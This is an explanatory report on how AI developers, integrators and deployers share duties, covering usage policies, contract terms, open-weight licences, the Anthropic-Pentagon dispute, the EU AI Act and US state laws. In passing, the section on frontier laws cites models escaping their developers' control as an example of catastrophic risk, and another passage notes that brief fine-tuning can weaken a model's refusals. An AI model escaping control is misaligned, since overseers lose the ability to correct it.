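A caution in a model card informs deployers but doesn't oblige them to do anything. A developer that wants to forbid a use can write an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. The policy binds customers only if they accept it as part of a contract or licence. Enforcing it is much easier when customers use the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off their access. It can't do this to someone who has downloaded a copy.

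### Prohibited uses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to its models, including people using another company's product built on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Both companies forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons, sexually exploit children, break into computer systems or commit fraud, among many other things.

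Anthropic's and OpenAI's use policies differ more on police work and politics. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute, and also forbids facial recognition and predictive policing. OpenAI allows law enforcement and national security uses that it has reviewed and approved. It bans political campaigning, whereas Anthropic's rules on elections mainly target deception and voter suppression. An integrator that switches from one company's model to the other's may therefore break a rule that did not previously apply to its product.

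### Extra duties for high-risk uses

Both companies allow many risky uses on condition that a person checks the results. Anthropic's conditions cover recommendations about an individual's health, legal rights, finances, job, housing and several other matters. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the individual must be told that AI produced it. If Claude controls machinery that could hurt someone, a person must be able to stop it, and a separate controller must enforce limits such as maximum speed and force.

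OpenAI bans the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and its list of areas is similar. It doesn't say who should review these actions, except that a licensed professional must be involved when a tool offers advice that requires a licence.

Suppose the rural clinic's supplier rebuilt its messaging product on Claude. Anthropic counts setting triage priority as a high-risk use, so a qualified person would have to review the ranking. A nurse who simply works down the list from the top isn't reviewing it. To comply, someone would have to look at the low-scored messages before the weekend, which would use up some of the time the product was meant to save.

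These duties might not apply to a medical note-taking tool like Nabla's, because Anthropic excludes internal drafts and summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation. Yet an invented sentence in a note can affect a patient's treatment. OpenAI left a similar gap when it cautioned about using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Another exclusion makes more sense. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a refusal.

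The rules also change. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of 2025 applied the requirements for high-risk uses only to outputs that consumers see. The current policy has no such limit and explicitly covers screening and ranking job candidates. An employer that used a model to sort applications internally could reasonably have thought itself exempt in 2025, but now needs a qualified reviewer.

OpenAI has also changed its rule on professional advice. The October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* by the law firm Baker Donelson. Muldowney and Bender objected in *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?* that this shifted the blame to users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for developers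 to protect themselves from claims.

The current wording is better targeted, because it applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. Unlike most people who ask ChatGPT about a medicine, a company selling a medical chatbot can hire a doctor. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. They also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information, and forbid them from relying mainly on it when making decisions about a patient.

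### From approving applications to monitoring use

OpenAI once tried to learn about each use in advance. The change log in its usage policies shows that until October 2022, developers building on its models had to submit their applications and wait for approval. An entry from February 2021 clarifies that OpenAI did not allow tools for generating tweets. In November 2022, the company stopped requiring registration and switched to automated and manual monitoring.

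Reviewing every application would be very slow now that so many businesses build on these models, but the change left OpenAI without a systematic record of what people intended to do. Monitoring shows what passes through the model but little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic could notice a customer asking Claude to write malicious software, for example, but its servers can't record whether a nurse checked a ranking, so Anthropic has to ask the customer. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the model.

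Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and its terms exclude liability for the consequences of a suspension. A clinic that depends on Claude to sort urgent messages therefore needs a backup way to sort them, even if it is confident that it is following the rules.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Anthropic's commercial terms make its usage policy binding by including it in the contract. They also make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement did the same, though OpenAI replaced that version in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

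The table uses the term indemnity, which is a promise to defend another party against a legal claim and pay what that party owes.

| Term | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges suitability | Customer | Customer |
| Promise about quality | None; sold "as is" | Service matches its documentation in all material respects |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
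| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs or certain breaches, including of the usage policy | Claims about its applications or content, or use in breach of the agreement |
| Cap on most other liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Suppose the supplier pays the model's developer $30,000 a year, and a patient wins $2 million from the supplier over a missed blood clot. Under Anthropic's terms, the cap would limit what the supplier could recover from the developer to $30,000, and a clause excluding indirect losses might leave it with nothing. The developer's indemnity wouldn't help, because it covers infringements of copyright and similar rights, not injuries.

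The customer's indemnity has no cap, so if the patient sued Anthropic over a use that broke Anthropic's policy, the supplier would have to cover all of Anthropic's costs. OpenAI's May 2025 terms were harsher on integrators in one respect, because a supplier could owe the same even if it had followed every rule, as long as the claim related to its application.

There is a fair argument for letting customers judge whether a model suits their use, because a developer that earns a few cents per request can't study every clinic, and each clinic knows its own patients. But customers need enough information to make that judgment. A developer that makes them responsible for evaluating the model but withholds its error rates deprives them of some of that information.

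OpenAI's promise that its service matched the documentation seems to offer more protection, but such a promise may not cover the test results in a system card. OpenAI's current service terms use "documentation" to mean the technical instructions on its developer website, so it is worth asking what the promise covers before signing.

None of these clauses binds the patient, who signed nothing, and some laws impose duties that a contract can't remove.

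### Missing policies for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't suspend anyone who has downloaded it, so developers rely on the documents that come with the model instead. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked which documents came with each of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

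| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The figure for safety is probably too high, because the team found that safety sections often contained only broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. The team searched the cards for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks. Information security was the most common subject, appearing in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256 and harmful bias in 183.

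Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords. Liang and colleagues had earlier found that cards for the 100 most popular models were much longer than the average across the whole site. Among models that are already popular, however, a deployer can infer almost nothing about the card from the download count. The developer's name is a better guide, since Meta and Google tended to cover more safety topics than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

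### Why permissive licences conflict with use policies

A licence could make a use policy binding, but 61.4% of the 500 models came with permissive licences, which allow almost any use. The most common were Apache 2.0, with 223 models, and MIT, with 63. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require users to accept anything, and sets out a complete list of conditions for passing the work on. It doesn't expressly prohibit restrictions on use, but Chae and colleagues conclude that these terms leave no legal room for a separate list of banned uses.

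Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba released most of them under Apache 2.0 and published a usage policy elsewhere that the model cards don't mention, so Chae and colleagues left the policy out of their count. A hospital that downloads a Qwen model receives broad permission from the licence and may never learn that Alibaba objects to certain uses. To enforce the policy, Alibaba would have to show that the hospital had agreed to it or at least had notice of it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

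Some developers avoid this conflict by writing their own licences. Meta's Llama licence and DeepSeek's licence for some of its models both include a use policy. Licences of this type covered 17.8% of the sample. Google's Gemma models, which made up another 3.4%, have a separate policy that the card refers to.

Even a custom licence may be hard to enforce. Open-source licences are essentially permissions to use copyrighted work, and no court has settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which come from automated training rather than a human author. The developer may also never find out about a breach.

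### A safety card, a standard policy and a new licence

Chae and colleagues propose making the card, the policy and the licence work together. Their safety card would disclose which other models influenced a model's training, including any whose outputs served as training data. They call the current lack of this information a "hidden heritage problem", because a deployer can't tell whether a model learned its refusals, or its faults, from another company's system. The card would also describe how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse, rather than general principles such as fairness.

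Developers would then adopt a standard template for use policies and attach the policy to a licence adapted from Apache 2.0. The new licence would refer to models and outputs instead of source code. It would cover rights beyond copyright, deal with training data and prompts, and specify whether people may use a model's outputs to train another model.

The main objection comes from the open-source movement. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans military or medical use doesn't meet its definition of open source. A software product can contain hundreds of components. Without this rule, an integrator might have to reconcile hundreds of lists of banned uses, and authors could exclude competitors or people whose politics they opposed.

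Chae and colleagues accept that the two approaches are incompatible and choose restrictions. A standard policy would reduce the number of conflicting lists, but somebody would still have to decide what it banned. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such bans are defensible only when they are clear and proportionate and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Bans that meet these conditions are the easiest to justify but probably add the least, because the law often already forbids the same conduct.

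Another criticism of the proposal is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is true of the supplier's engineers, but not necessarily of a rural clinic that uses their product.

For enforcement, Chae and colleagues suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, letting users report violations, and having sites such as Hugging Face remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. The acknowledgement step is more likely to lead an honest integrator to drop a bad plan than to stop a criminal, who would click through it. Chae and colleagues leave open how to measure whether their framework reduces misuse, but suggest comparing misuse rates across models with more and less complete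 documentation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can also fail because the customer refuses its limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a US appeals court's account of the best-known example. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later.

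On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, although the department could simply have bought another model. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision and lost two to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, or having contractors do so, posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it and Judge Henderson dissented.

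On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation of the company (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case on 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

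The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting control over its tools, but this is a much weaker reason to penalise a company that stated its limits openly and declined to sell without them than to choose a different supplier. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, and an army can't easily rely on software that its maker might restrict in the middle of an operation. If the ruling stands, other developers may hesitate to insist on limits with a government customer, even when they know a model isn't reliable enough for the job.

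Few deployers have the Pentagon's bargaining power. A small business such as a clinic usually has to accept the standard terms or find another product, so the same type of contract that failed to restrain a government department can leave the business with most of the risk.

### When a right to restrict creates a duty to police

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to act against customers but don't promise to do so. Anthropic "may" warn, limit or suspend a customer it suspects of a violation. OpenAI may review or remove other companies' applications in ChatGPT, but states that it has "no obligation" to. Their caution is understandable, because a company that promised to inspect every application could face blame for each one it missed. If writing a rule created a duty to check every customer, developers might write fewer rules. Inspection could also intrude on other people's privacy, since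 the developer's staff might have to read patients' messages to check how the clinic uses a model.

A right to restrict use should not, therefore, create a general duty to search for violations. But a developer should act once it has good evidence of a dangerous use and can easily stop it. Otherwise, it gets credit for a rule it doesn't apply. Amazon, for example, could have asked the sheriff's office which Rekognition threshold it used, instead of only publishing a guideline. Whether a customer's breach also protects the developer in court is a separate legal question.

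Developers of open-weight models can do much less after release, so they should think harder beforehand about uses they would want to stop. Companies that run their models on their own servers can check the riskiest customers without checking everyone. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that wants to rank patients by urgency needs human review but not prior approval.

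## How regulation divides duties between developers and deployers

Regulators can impose duties on every company in the chain, whatever their contracts say. The European Union does this through a single general law, the AI Act of 2024, which assigns duties by role. The United States has no federal equivalent, so a deployer there has to check the rules for its industry and state.

Much of the AI Act is not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply.

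### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A company that trains a general-purpose model and releases it is the model's provider. A company that sells a finished AI system under its own name is the system's provider, even if another company trained the model inside it. In the clinic example, the software firm is the system's provider and the clinic is a deployer.

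The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, so whoever defines that purpose helps determine whether these duties apply.

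The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements, including the context and conditions of use. Both an intended-use entry and a sales brochure can therefore have legal consequences in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would still be high-risk if its provider excluded high-risk uses in the terms of service but promoted them in its examples or marketing.

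The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition of intended purpose names the provider, so White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) is unconvincing when it objects that the definition of misuse doesn't settle whose intention counts. But the handbook is right that foreseeable misuse is a vague concept, because the Act's definition doesn't indicate how likely a misuse must be before a provider should foresee it, or how thoroughly the provider must look for possible misuses.

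The concept of foreseeable misuse also has limited reach, because a provider has to warn deployers about such misuse only if its system is high-risk. For example, if a general chatbot isn't high-risk, its provider doesn't have to write the instructions in which a warning would appear, even though it's easy to predict that recruiters will paste CVs into the chatbot.

From 2 December 2026, the Act goes further for one kind of harm by prohibiting certain systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks this rule, even without intending its system for that purpose, if the system's design makes such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable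 safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material. In this case, the EU expects the developer to anticipate how others will use its product and to correct misuse that people report later.

### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and the circumstances that may change that accuracy. They must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, human oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs. The instructions are similar to a properly completed model card, but they describe the whole system and a regulator can enforce the requirement to provide them.

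If the clinic's messaging product were a high-risk system in Europe, the software firm would have to write these instructions. It would almost certainly have to include the 500-character limit, since cutting off the end of a message affects accuracy. The firm would have more discretion over results for particular groups, which it must report only "when appropriate". It might argue that a separate error rate for older men was unnecessary, though that would be hard to justify for a product that ranks patients.

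### What deployers must do

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. When deployers use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people, they must tell those people.

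As under Anthropic's usage policy, it would not be enough for a nurse to simply work down the list. The clinic would also have to compare its patients' messages with those described in the instructions, and would probably notice that the instructions did not cover dictated Portuguese.

Article 26 also requires deployers to report problems. A deployer with reason to think the system may be dangerous, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must notify the provider immediately. Developers could learn from these reports about conditions they never tested. But deployers can only report problems they notice, and the clinic might blame a late diagnosis on a busy weekend without suspecting the software.

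### When a deployer becomes the provider

The roles are not fixed. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

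A contract can allocate the duties differently when a company rebrands a system. Article 25 makes no such allowance for the other two situations.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The size of the change doesn't matter, so a hospital might become the provider of a finished triage product if its engineers added one line of code that set a 500-character limit. The Commission has said it will publish guidance on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

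When the role passes to another company, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help its successor. The July 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also makes refusal punishable by a fine, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most large companies.

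If the original provider clearly specifies that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, it has no duty to cooperate or hand over the documentation.

### An employer that screens applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a logistics company in Spain pays for a general chatbot that its staff use for letters and summaries. In 2028, it receives 400 applications for 20 warehouse jobs. A recruiter uploads the CVs, asks the chatbot to score each applicant from 1 to 10, and interviews the 40 with the highest scores.

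Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates are high-risk uses under Annex III. The company has given the chatbot a new purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though nobody has changed the chatbot's code or trained the model further. It is also the deployer because it uses the system. DLA Piper (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, reasoning that the user determines the specific use and so may take on the provider's obligations.

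The recruiter's involvement doesn't change the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task. A tool that only sorted CVs by date might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability almost certainly counts as profiling.

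As the provider, the company would need a risk management process, technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which it could usually carry out itself. It would also have to register the system in an EU database. As the deployer, it would have to arrange competent oversight, keep logs and tell the 400 applicants about the system.

How much help it could demand depends on what the chatbot's provider had said about recruitment.

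| Chatbot provider's position on recruitment | Provider of the screening system | What the chatbot's provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes it | Chatbot's provider | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Neither promotes nor excludes it | Probably the employer | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |
| Clearly excludes it, and markets the chatbot accordingly | Employer | No duty to cooperate |

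The middle case is the least certain, because a chatbot advertised for any office task has arguably been advertised for recruitment. A provider whose usage policy allows customers to rank job candidates, as Anthropic's does, would struggle to argue that it had clearly excluded that use.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* discusses a similar case, in which staff screen CVs with Copilot although Microsoft's policy forbids it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted in the article, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it. This is a real danger, since a manager may not know how each recruiter uses Copilot. It is less clear that an employee acting against company policy would make the employer a provider. An employer that bans the practice, checks whether staff obey and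 buys a proper recruitment tool has a much better defence than one that never checked how its staff used Copilot.

### What integrators learn about a general-purpose model

An integrator that builds a product on a general-purpose model needs information about the model before it can write instructions for its own customers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's developer to give integrators enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which are much less demanding than those for a high-risk system.

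| Information | High-risk system, for deployers | General-purpose model, for integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose or tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Not listed | Yes |
| Measured accuracy | Yes | Not listed |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy | Yes | Not listed |
| Results for particular groups | When appropriate | Not listed |
| Risks from foreseeable misuse | Yes | Not listed |
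| Data used in training and testing | When appropriate | Type, origin and preparation |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Not listed | Yes |

Annex XII entitles an integrator to know how many parameters a model has, but not to see any error rates. Developers must include test results in the documentation they keep for the authorities. An integrator could argue that the general duty in Article 53 also covers test results, because nobody can understand a model's limitations without them. That reading is sensible, but the developer can reply that it has supplied everything listed in Annex XII, subject to its right to protect trade secrets.

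The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*. Ticks beside each entry show whether the information is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers must give integrators the information marked for them without waiting for a request. This information includes the model's intended or prohibited uses, in about 200 words, and the types of system for which it is or isn't suitable, in up to 300 words.

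The form has no field for test results or known failures. It has one for how developers looked for bias in the training data, but only the authorities receive the answer, which would be very useful to an integrator building a recruitment tool. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that developers that sign the code "may choose" to complete the form, so they can also supply the information in another format.

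Many open-weight models are exempt from even these requirements. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare documentation for integrators, provided they publish the parameters and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could spread widely. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that openness is supposed to ensure enough transparency. Integrators can run and test an open-weight model themselves, which is an advantage over a closed one, but they can't learn from the parameters which tests the developer ran or where the model failed.

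The guidelines define "free and open-source" strictly. A developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, so a developer may ban some dangerous applications and remain exempt.

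### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

An integrator that trains a model further could become the provider of a new model. The Act doesn't specify how much further training this takes. Under the Commission's guidelines, the integrator becomes a provider if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is further training that uses one-third of the computing power that went into the original model.

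If a model was trained with 3×10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), a firm that fine-tunes it using more than one-third of that amount, or 1×10²⁵ operations, becomes its provider.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters would reach 3×10²⁵ operations with 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (2×10¹¹) × (2.5×10¹³) = 3×10²⁵

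Now suppose the firm fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 100 million tokens of recruitment records:

6 × (2×10¹¹) × (1×10⁸) = 1.2×10²⁰

The firm would need about 83,000 times as much computing power to cross the threshold. That would mean training on more than 8 trillion tokens, which no recruitment agency has. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

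The threshold changes if the firm doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it.

| What the firm knows | Threshold in operations |
|---|---|
| The original model took 3×10²⁵ | 1×10²⁵ |
| Compute unknown; model has systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Compute unknown; any other general-purpose model | About 3.3×10²² |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk, so the middle row would apply here. A firm that used 5×10²⁴ operations would be a provider only if it didn't know the original figure. The code of practice's form makes this odd result more likely, because it lists the amount of training compute as information for the authorities only. Integrators receive just a range for the number of parameters and nothing about the quantity of data, so they would struggle to estimate the compute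 themselves.

A firm that crossed the threshold would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification and the new training data. The Commission justifies the transfer by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This is one of the few places where EU guidance explicitly transfers duties because the original developer cannot foresee the effects of a change.

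The computing power used to modify a model is a convenient measure, but a poor guide to how much the model's behavior will change. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or make its answers worse in another language, while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most companies adapt models without excessive regulation. That is reasonable for paperwork about copyright and training data, but a modification below the threshold is not necessarily safe, and the original model card may no longer describe the result.

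Even if the recruitment firm stays below the threshold, it still has other duties. If it sells the fine-tuned model as a tool for ranking applicants, it is the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### When the EU duties apply

The original AI Act would have applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Published accounts differ on the amendment's adoption date. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, but the amending regulation is dated 8 July. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

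| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

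The rules on instructions, deployers' duties and changes of role are all postponed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause, and it clearly isn't one for developers of general-purpose models.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The amendment's preamble extends this exception to later copies of the same type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged recruitment tool after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. An employer therefore has reason to ask when a product first went on sale, as well as whether it complies. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030.

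The rules for medical software may change further. The Commission has until August 2027 to limit some of the Act's requirements where product laws already give equal or better protection. A European clinic can't yet be sure how much of its supplier's duty to provide instructions will come from the AI Act and how much from medical device law.

### Duties without the evidence to meet them

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the logistics company, by choosing a new purpose, takes on duties that require knowledge of how someone else built the system. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, but the company has never seen the model's training data. It must also state how accurately the chatbot scores warehouse applicants, which the chatbot's provider has probably never measured.

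The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* recognises that integrators need a good understanding of a model to meet their own obligations. Yet Annex XII doesn't list test results, and the logistics company might not receive even the Annex XII information, because it is using a finished chatbot rather than building a model into a product. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses, the company can't demand the provider's help.

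There is still a good case for placing the duty on the company. It chose to let software influence who gets a job, and it alone knows what the job involves. It can get some of the information it needs by having two experienced recruiters score 200 old applications and comparing their scores with the chatbot's. It could also check whether the chatbot's scores change when only an applicant's name or age is altered. If the chatbot's provider had the whole duty, it would be responsible for a use it had openly forbidden.

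A company that can't gather this evidence shouldn't use the chatbot to screen people, and the law may do some good by making such use expensive. The company could buy a tool from a provider that has accepted responsibility for recruitment. But that provider will often be an integrator that has the same difficulty with its own suppliers. The amended Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the developer of a model with millions of downloads could sign an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on it.

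The exclusion clause is harder to defend. A developer that forbids high-risk uses can reasonably refuse to do the deployer's testing, but it has much less justification for withholding failures it already knows about, since sharing an existing list takes little effort and could prevent harm. The EU could have required every provider to disclose known failures and let exclusions remove only the other duties.

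### Model cards in American health software

The closest American equivalent to a compulsory model card is a federal rule on health records software. The US Department of Health and Human Services certifies such software, and hospitals have strong financial reasons to use certified products. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes" of that tool. These include its intended use, intended patients, cautions about out-of-scope use, the data used to develop it, its test results and the plans for keeping it accurate.

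This list suits a hospital's needs better than Annex XII does. Developers must disclose how well the tool performed in their own tests, and the list also covers tests on outside data and checks of performance in local use. Before switching on a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital could see whether anyone had tested it elsewhere.

The rule has two large gaps. First, a developer can state that some information, including the results of outside tests, isn't available, though a buyer can treat a missing test as a warning. Second, the rule concentrates on tools that the records company supplies. If a hospital adds another company's tool, the records software must provide a place to record the tool's attributes, but the records company doesn't have to find them out. The rule also doesn't require any tool to reach a particular standard of accuracy.

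In December 2025, the department proposed removing these model card requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation. This would save developers the cost of preparing and updating the information. The people who choose and monitor the software need the list of 31 attributes most, though doctors probably seldom open it during an appointment. Without the requirements, a hospital with little bargaining power may not get the same information by asking developers for it.

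### Colorado's law on developers and deployers

Colorado came closer than any other state to the EU's approach. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and health care. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to give deployers information about training data, testing, intended uses and known limitations, while deployers had to assess the system's impact and notify the people affected.

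Those duties never took effect. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, after businesses objected to its cost and breadth, and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

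The replacement keeps the exchange of information but removes much of the pressure to act on it. A Colorado employer will receive a list of known limitations and will have to explain a rejection, but it will no longer have to assess in advance whether those limitations matter for its own applicants. A rejected applicant may well find the explanation useful, but it comes after the decision, and an applicant who sees only their own case can't detect a pattern of errors across 400 cases.

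### Frontier laws in California and New York

California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, usually called frontier models. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the model in the fine-tuning example, which used 3×10²⁵. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

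New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws address catastrophic risks, which differ from the problem a deployer faces. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include models that help create biological weapons or escape their developers' control. Ranking one patient's blood clot too low falls far short of that definition, even if a model makes the same mistake in hundreds of clinics, because each case is a separate incident.

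California requires developers to publish a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This gives deployers some information, but a developer can comply with an entry as broad as "general assistant". The developer doesn't have to test the model for the uses it names or publish an error rate for any of them.

The frontier laws' focus on severe risks is defensible, because only the developer can examine a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a clinic could not protect the public from a biological weapon by testing its own software. The laws may also explain why system cards cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at such length, although developers were publishing such material before the laws existed. A hospital in Albany will be able to read how a developer guards against those dangers, but it will have to ask its supplier or run its own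 test to find out how often the model misses an urgent message.

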